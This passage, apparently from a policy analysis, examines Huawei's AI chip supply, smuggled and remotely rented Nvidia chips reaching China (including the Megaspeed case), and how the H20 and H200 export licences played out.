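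Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, gave a much larger estimate at the September event. He expected that within two years six or seven Chinese laboratories would be aiming to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and said that each would need a cluster of about 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips. At late-2026 rates, Chinese memory would be enough for 0.8 to 2.4 million 950DTs over two years. These laboratories could therefore need anywhere from half of that supply to far more than all of it, not counting the chips others would buy to serve users.

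Liao has systems to sell, and his estimate is closer to what companies would like to buy than to what they have ordered. At the quoted price, 200,000 cards would cost 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, which few Chinese AI companies could pay. But there is a shortage even without his figure, because ByteDance's budget and DeepSeek's plan together come to 500,000 950DTs, more than one and a half times the year's estimated output.

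### Offers and sales abroad

Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without a confirmed deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Xu says a few countries have received some, but he didn't name them. The main known offers were all small or of unknown size.

| Place | Huawei's offer | Known outcome | American deals there |
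|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand chips | No completed deal | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for two Gulf companies |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 chips | None announced | $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | No decision announced | $4.3 billion Nvidia partnership, from 2023 |
| Latin America, June 2026 | None yet | Huawei was considering it | |

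In 2025 Huawei offered its Gulf and Southeast Asian customers the 910B, its second-best chip, because it couldn't make enough 910Cs. That November the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 of Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). According to the department's announcement, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, Huawei would need about 260,000 950DTs to match one company's full allowance in total processing performance (TPP), or 175,000 if only 8-bit arithmetic counts. Either number is more than half of the 950DTs it will make in 2026.

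The Egyptian bid is the best documented. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training, plus 600 more 950s or older 910Bs for running models, and promised to finish within 12 months. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, notes that the sale would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips. Even if all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 270 Nvidia B300s, which would fill fewer than four of Nvidia's racks.

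The State Department nevertheless began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. After President Xi visited Cairo in early September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre with Nvidia technology. At $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy at most 25,000 B300s, which would use only about a quarter of the 200 megawatts, so the sum may not cover the whole project. But even 2,500 B300s would have nine times the computing power Huawei offered. Egypt could still buy Huawei's chips for its government data centres.

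Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei in September for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its own control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, adds that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia had still not chosen a supplier when Wang (2026) reported on the plan in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware, but her office soon retracted the remarks.

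The choice of the 910C is odd, because it had just sold out in China and Huawei has nearly used up its stockpile of the foreign memory that goes into it. Either Huawei had set some chips aside, or it would have to take them from Chinese customers. The partnership with Nvidia that the local utility group YTL announced in December 2023 is also worth $4.3 billion, nearly nine times as much as the whole Huawei project.

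Scarcity is only part of the reason for Huawei's lack of sales abroad. American officials have warned foreign companies against using Ascend chips, and buyers usually prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The small number of chips Huawei offered, which at first didn't include its best ones, is a clearer sign of scarcity than the lack of sales.

These countries are also a poor test of the claim about buyers whom America refuses, because the United States is willing to sell to all of them, under licence where necessary. Outside China, the buyers it refuses are mainly in countries such as Russia and Iran. Xu's policy of serving customers who can't buy elsewhere could help them. A few hundred Ascends would be useful to a military laboratory, and American controls can't reliably deny it computing power if Huawei is willing to sell to it. But training a leading model would take far more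 chips than Huawei has offered any foreign buyer.

### Whether supply abroad could grow

Foreign customers can now rent Ascend chips that stay in China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Huawei and several partners opened a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of 950DTs on China's southern coast for customers abroad. At Huawei's quoted price, that budget would cover at most 4,000 cards. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November. Renting makes it easier for Huawei to serve foreign customers without a large commitment, because it can return the chips to Chinese users when a contract ends.

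Forecasts for later years conflict. Zuhair's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports a Bernstein prediction that China's output of AI chips will outgrow its own demand. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse, because demand for computing power is growing exponentially as models improve. Xu, who knows how many orders Huawei can't fill, guesses some time after 2029, which is closer to McGuire's view. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $95 billion) by 2030, according to The Straits Times. That is about eight times the revenue that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026, so Chinese makers would have to expand a great deal to supply the whole domestic market, before exporting anything.

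Bernstein could still be right about some chips. Huawei could have a surplus of 950PRs, which don't need fast memory, while 950DTs remain scarce. It could then export chips for running models long before it had any to spare for training them.

Huawei could prove that it had chips to spare by delivering tens of thousands of current Ascend chips to a foreign customer while Chinese buyers were getting their orders on time and at falling prices. Large exports alone wouldn't prove it, because Beijing wants Chinese technology to spread abroad and could tell Huawei to serve an important foreign government while companies at home wait, leaving China's own developers with less computing power. New bids and cloud services are even weaker evidence unless Huawei says how many chips they involve. The known numbers so far are in the low thousands.

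## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have also used American chips that no one was licensed to sell them. Some are smuggled into China through diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or country. Others stay in data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent them remotely, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

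### How the chips reach Chinese users

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which resell them to distributors, cloud companies and data-centre operators in many countries. The chips can be diverted at any later sale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

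In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

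According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes this account.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling them. An operator buys the chips openly, installs them in Malaysia or Singapore, and sells time on them. Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). In 2025 SemiAnalysis described ByteDance's access to chips abroad as "unfettered" and counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone.

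### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of smuggling have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thought in late 2023 that the volume was still fairly low but would rise. In 2025 the Financial Times traced about $1 billion of sales using contracts, company documents and sources with direct knowledge, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

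SemiAnalysis has since published a far larger figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for that market. (The data-centre industry often measures chips by the electricity they use.) Nanos, Patel and Sherman repeated the figure in *No Red Flags* (4 December 2026) and explained some of the evidence.

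SemiAnalysis's main method is to subtract the chips installed in known data centres outside China from the chips leaving factories, and it consistently finds more shipped than installed. But besides any smuggled chips, the difference includes counting errors, chips waiting in warehouses and chips in data centres that SemiAnalysis has missed. A 5 percent error in counting Nvidia's 2026 output alone would come to about 300,000 chips. SemiAnalysis sells access to its full data, so most readers can't check the result.

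Nanos and colleagues also use public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. When a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does. Smuggled servers can appear in China's figures because an importer who helps to break American law may have no reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs.

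The category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the machines coming through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical value for a server with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. Nanos and colleagues call these statistics "infallible", which is too strong. They believe re-exports from the United States are China's largest source of chips, yet under the January 2026 rule, licensed H200s also travel from Taiwan to China by way of the United States. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those H200s have arrived, so licensed chips could explain only a small part of the total.

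### Converting gigawatts into chips

The number of chips in 1.5 gigawatts depends on their type and on whether the figure covers the chips alone, the whole servers, or the data centre's cooling as well. An H100 or H200 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and a server with eight of them draws about 10.2, or 1.3 per chip. A B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 draws roughly 137, or 1.9 per chip. Cooling and other overheads might add 30 percent. Dividing 1.5 million kilowatts by the power per chip gives:

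| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | If all are H100s or H200s | If all are B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Whole servers | 1.2 million | 800,000 |
| Servers, cooling and other overheads | 900,000 | 600,000 |

SemiAnalysis measured Malaysia's data centres by the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. If it did the same here, the middle row applies, and about a million chips is a reasonable estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies one kilowatt per chip, which is too little once the rest of the server is included.

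The OBON case provides a rough check. Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the best-known case, paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. At that price, OBON's $2.5 billion would have bought about 74,000 chips. If those chips needed 100 megawatts, each used 1.35 kilowatts, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.1 million chips.

Measured by 8-bit performance, 800,000 B300s have the computing power of 2 million H100s, so the estimated range for smuggled chips is 1.2 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips arrived over several years, but if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, they have given China more computing power than a year of Huawei's production would.

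### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Alibaba also reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. These ties matter legally because Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell Megaspeed the chips if the company or its ultimate parent was really headquartered in China.

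The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published an outline of the investigation on 16 November. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

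When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. But Grunewald cites Bloomberg reporting that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses, so outsiders can't tell whether any are still missing.

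The largest allegation, which is among the hardest to check, comes from two people who know Alice Huang. They told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's, and the company denies smuggling. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. American lawmakers are examining Jensen Huang's personal relationship with her because some US officials suspect she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she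 is a spy, and Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information.

In late November, BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

Days later, Bloomberg reported that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips was at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, said it was a sample shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got to China (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte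 Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). This is strong evidence that one banned machine reached China, but weak evidence about Megaspeed's 136,000 chips.

### What Nvidia's chief executive has said

In May 2025, Jensen Huang denied that there was any evidence of diversion. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could slip one into a backpack, and *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him as saying that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". But weight does little to stop smugglers who use ordinary freight, and the machine in Shanghai was one of these heavy systems.

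At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Mollman reports. He still didn't believe that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so.

That statement could be true even if the largest estimates of smuggling are right, because it concerns what Nvidia believed about its own customers, and many of the chips pass through several companies after Nvidia sells them. He also told the senators that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China, according to CBS News. Investigators can learn how much Nvidia tried to find out when a young company ordered billions of dollars' worth of servers only from Nvidia's internal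 records, which the committee's chairman has told the company to preserve.

### The effects of closing the rental route

The November 2026 rule disrupted the rental business within days. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Banks paused loans for related projects. The rental price of B300s fell, and data centres in Asia began looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The fall in price is good evidence that Chinese companies had been renting a large share of these chips.

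SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the 4 December article. If it were all rental income, at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, it would cover the rent on about 120,000 chips for three years. Much of the business could return, because "delayed" includes projects whose owners are waiting for a licence. One cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

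SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and run finished models abroad. That would make sense under the rule, whose threshold hinders training more than it does serving users. Moving training back would also increase demand for AI chips in China, where Huawei is already short of them. The rule may therefore make smuggling more profitable at the same time that many servers in Southeast Asia lose their customers.

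### What leakage means for the supply argument

If Huawei could meet Chinese companies' needs, few of them would go to this trouble. A smuggled server has no warranty or support from Nvidia, several middlemen may take a profit on it, and supplies can stop whenever the police arrest one of them. At $40,000 each, 72 B300s would cost $2.9 million, about a fifth of the $14 million Shanghai loan, so either the lender had other security or a rack is worth far more in China than elsewhere.

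Buyers may want Nvidia's chips for their software and quality even when Huawei has enough chips to sell. In that case, the claim that Chinese rivals could supply the market fails because Huawei's chips are not good enough for the work, rather than because it has too few. The legal rentals are also evidence that Huawei cannot supply enough suitable chips, since companies as large as ByteDance and Alibaba would be among the first customers it served.

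Leakage also supports part of the case against the controls. If smuggled and rented chips make up 45 percent of China's computing power, in line with Grunewald's "almost half", Chinese companies have about 80 percent more computing power than they would without those chips (45 ÷ 55). The controls would then deny them much less than the rules suggest. The argument that the controls are leaky is much stronger than the argument that Huawei has made them irrelevant.

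The two criticisms call for different policies. If Huawei could fill the gap, enforcement would not restore the controls' effect, but the United States can try to stop smuggling and renting. Leakage also weakens the claim that Nvidia is losing all its Chinese sales, because Nvidia was paid for the smuggled chips. At Megaspeed's average price, 800,000 to 1.2 million chips would have brought Nvidia and the server makers $27 billion to $41 billion.

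Licensed sales could replace some of the smuggling. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, many of them H200s, according to The Wire China. Once buyers can get the H200 legally, they have less reason to smuggle it. But they still can't legally buy Blackwell chips like those in the Shanghai rack.

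### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips. On 26 March 2026, House lawmakers cleared the bill for a full House vote, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. BISI also notes that smugglers have deceived inspectors who visited data centres, which is one reason to check the chips electronically.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only that chip holds and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, less than half the distance to mainland China.

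A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network can delay a message from a nearby chip. A chip cut off from the internet won't answer at all. The method therefore can't find a smuggled chip in China, but officials can use it to learn which chips are probably where they should be and which sites to inspect. It also does nothing about renting, since a chip in Malaysia will show the correct location even when it serves a company in Beijing.

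Nvidia has objected to building hidden tracking or shutdown controls into chips because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia could also lose customers over such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips. Checking a chip's location doesn't require a shutdown control, but a foreign government may not trust that the chip lacks one.

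Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. The location software Nvidia announced in December 2025 was optional for customers. A voluntary system can help honest operators notice missing servers, but dishonest operators have no reason to use it. Nvidia could make its use a condition of sale or support in high-risk countries. Huang also said that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

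### Money for enforcement

The Commerce and Justice departments point to 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and to penalties in export cases 18 times as high as under Biden. These figures measure the government's effort better than its success. At Megaspeed's average price per chip, the smuggling ring that the Justice Department made public in December 2025 would have handled fewer than 5,000 chips. Other governments are also pursuing smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

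Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from about $191 million. This budget has to cover every kind of export control, and Megaspeed alone spent nearly 20 times as much on Nvidia servers. More inspectors would help, since the profits from one large diversion could exceed the cost of many inspections. But American agents need the host government's consent to inspect a foreign data centre, and the November rule has given BIS many new licence applications to review. BIS can also be slow to act with the staff it already has. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after inspecting the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

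## Whether selling American chips holds back China's chip makers

The United States has twice approved sales of Nvidia chips to China, first the H20 in 2025 and then the much stronger H200. Supporters expected the sales to slow Huawei's growth as well as earn money. They argued that Huawei would become able to supply the Chinese market sooner if Chinese companies had nothing else to buy, which could be true even if Huawei can't supply that market today.

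### The case for selling

A shortage of American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy worse Chinese ones. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published by the Washington research institute Brookings, predicts that Huawei will invest more in AI if American restrictions open up markets for it at home and abroad. It proposes weakening that incentive by selling China highly capable American chips, though not the most capable.

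The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. It notes that China wants to meet at least 70 percent of its own semiconductor needs by the end of the decade, with products good enough to replace imports. An Ascend chip that is clearly worse than an H200 may be good enough if the H200 isn't for sale.

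When Alibaba buys an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei loses the sale and the customer complaints that would have helped it improve its chips. SMIC, which makes the Ascend, processes fewer wafers and so has fewer chances to find the causes of its faults.

The software argument is similar. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls small programs, or kernels, to do each calculation on the chip. Nvidia and its customers have spent almost twenty years tuning kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's software. A developer who switches to Huawei's Ascend chips needs equivalent kernels for CANN, Huawei's software, and one slow or faulty kernel can hold up a whole training run. But each company that fixes such a problem and shares the result makes switching easier for the next. If a shortage forces several large developers to switch at once, Huawei could gain in a few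 years the software support it failed to get by persuading developers to switch.

ITIF also argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country."

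The last part of the case concerns the rest of the world. Brookings points out that Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. A company there planning a data centre may prefer chips from the same supplier, unless American chips are much better. If Huawei's chips nearly catch up, those countries could end up with AI systems built entirely on Huawei products. In his Senate statement, Huang wanted both to build the world's AI on American technology and to give Americans priority for chips. These aims conflict whenever Nvidia can't make enough for everyone.

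### What Huawei would lose

Opponents of chip sales reply that Beijing will support Chinese chip makers whatever the United States sells. ITIF's own figures show that the Chinese government created semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion yuan in 2019, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in 2024. Beijing's support therefore began before the controls, though they may have made the effort more urgent.

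ITIF also treats the Ascend 910B and 910C as proof that American restrictions pushed Huawei to make better chips in mainland China. They are weak evidence of this because TSMC made nearly three million of their dies in Taiwan.

Huawei doesn't depend on AI chip sales to fund its research. It spent about $25 billion on research in 2024, more than three times what it earned from AI chips in 2025, and most of its revenue comes from phones and network equipment. Losing sales to American chips would hurt a specialist such as Cambricon much more. And as long as Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it makes, an American competitor takes few of its customers.

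The software argument holds even when Huawei has no chips to spare, because developers can still neglect CANN, Huawei's chip software. When DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it went back to Nvidia. Without that option, it would have had to keep working on the problem.

But Chinese developers don't need licensed H200s to keep using CUDA. They have older Nvidia chips, as well as smuggled and rented ones. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). If the cards need no licence, each must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, so 3 million of them would have at most the arithmetic power of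 910,000 H200s, which is about equal to Huawei's entire output in 2026.

Huawei is also making CUDA a weaker barrier by designing the Ascend 950 to run programs in much the same way as Nvidia's chips. The better this works, the more easily a Chinese company can move software it writes on Nvidia chips today to Huawei's later.

### Nvidia's revenue and the other buyers

Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). A year later, quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, with about 2.1 percent of it from licensed sales to China (黃, 2026, *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*). Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

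Nvidia has ample money for research. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it reported adjusted operating expenses of $8.2 billion and adjusted operating income of $64 billion, so it could have multiplied its research spending and still made a profit. ITIF's argument therefore doesn't describe Nvidia's position in 2026. It was stronger before the controls, when, according to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and it may become stronger again if demand elsewhere falls.

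When chips are scarce, selling one to China leaves another buyer without one. According to TrendForce, Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of capacity and that customers were fully using even its Hopper and Ampere chips, the generations that include the H200 and the A100. Nvidia's forecast of rapid growth without China suggests that its newest chips were still scarce a year later.

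There is less evidence of demand for older chips. Customers who still use their old H200s heavily won't necessarily buy new ones when they could get a Blackwell or a Rubin. Rental prices for B300s fell in Asia in November 2026 after the remote-access rule cut off Chinese customers, which makes an H200 less attractive. The unofficial price of an H200 server in China has tripled, but the US and Chinese governments both restrict supply there, so that price is weak evidence of demand elsewhere.

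Making new H200s still takes factory capacity that Nvidia could put to better use. Two H200s need about as much silicon and memory as one B300, which does 1.9 times as much arithmetic as the pair at 4 bits and about 1.3 times as much at 8 bits. The H200 and B300 use different versions of TSMC's packaging, so Nvidia can't always make one in place of the other. But three million H200s would take roughly the silicon and memory of 1.5 million B300s, a quarter of the number of AI chips Nvidia makes in a year.

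Selling chips to China deprives other customers of very little if Nvidia has already made the chips and hardly anyone else wants them. This was true of the surplus H20s that Nvidia had made for China when the US government blocked the chip in April 2025.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped shipments. The US government began issuing licences in July, and a few Chinese customers received them. Fortune reported that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, although the company sold some of the stock elsewhere.

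In the next quarter, H20 sales were only about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary, large orders never materialised because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Nvidia's sales under the licences totalled about $60 million, which would be about 5,000 chips at $12,000 each.

McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. Chinese companies were short of computing power, so he saw no other good reason to turn the H20 down. Trump approved the better H200 that December, which fits this explanation, but Beijing then kept most H200s out as well. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or it may have meant what it said about reducing its dependence on American technology.

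### The H200 in 2026

A few days before Trump's announcement, a reporter asked Huang whether Beijing would let companies buy the H200. "We don't know. We have no clue," he said, according to the Taipei Times (2025). By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

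Beijing allowed some Nvidia H200 chips in during the summer of 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. This requirement conflicts with the American terms, so the companies could hardly use the rest of their allowance.

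On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

| | H20, from July 2025 | H200, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American licences | A few customers | Ten companies, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each |
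| Orders | The large ones never came | Total unknown |
| Chinese policy | Refused imports | Case-by-case import licences |
| Chips in mainland China | About 5,000, judging by revenue | About 40,000 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | None reported | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's revenue | About $60 million in total | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |

Two unnamed people told Reuters that 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the others. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported. Nearly all of them would also have had to arrive within four months of Kessler's testimony. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the figure may be too high. At the same assumed price, Nvidia's reported sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, twice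 as many as seem to have reached the mainland.

Beijing's restrictions probably kept most of the chips out, but they may not explain why Nvidia stopped shipping. Kress spoke the day after BIS filed the remote-access rule, and Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls the same day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). The halt may also be temporary, since by 23 November the board had put Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, back in charge (PBS News, 2026, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*). But further sales faced opposition in Congress, where the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said at the December hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed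 shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Chinese companies wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, or about $110,000 per chip. That was three times what Huawei was quoting for a 950DT card, although the H200 does only about twice as much arithmetic. The H200 price also includes the rest of the server, which accounts for some of the gap. Buyers who could get enough suitable chips from Huawei wouldn't pay so much for a model that Nvidia launched in 2023.

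### Why the episodes can't settle cause and effect

Huawei's sales grew throughout. Its shipments of AI chips in China nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and it expected its revenue from them to rise by about 60 percent in 2026. In May 2026 Huang said that Huawei had enjoyed a record year and was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). But IDC found that Nvidia was still shipping more chips in China than Huawei was.

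Huawei made most of its 2025 chips from dies and memory that it had acquired before the US government blocked Nvidia's H20. It also grew in 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely. The restrictions on Nvidia may have helped Huawei charge more or find customers faster, but they didn't create the supplies that let it ship more chips.

Huawei sold out of the 910C and raised the price of the 950DT in the same months that the H200s arrived, but this is weak evidence that sales of American chips do Huawei no harm. The 40,000 H200s have less than 5 percent of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei's prices also depend on the cost of memory.

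American officials approved H200 sales to China partly because they believed Huawei was getting stronger, and Beijing may have restricted the chip for the same reason. If so, Huawei's progress helped cause the policies as well as being affected by them. Chinese companies were also using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so they still had alternatives to Huawei when licensed sales stopped.

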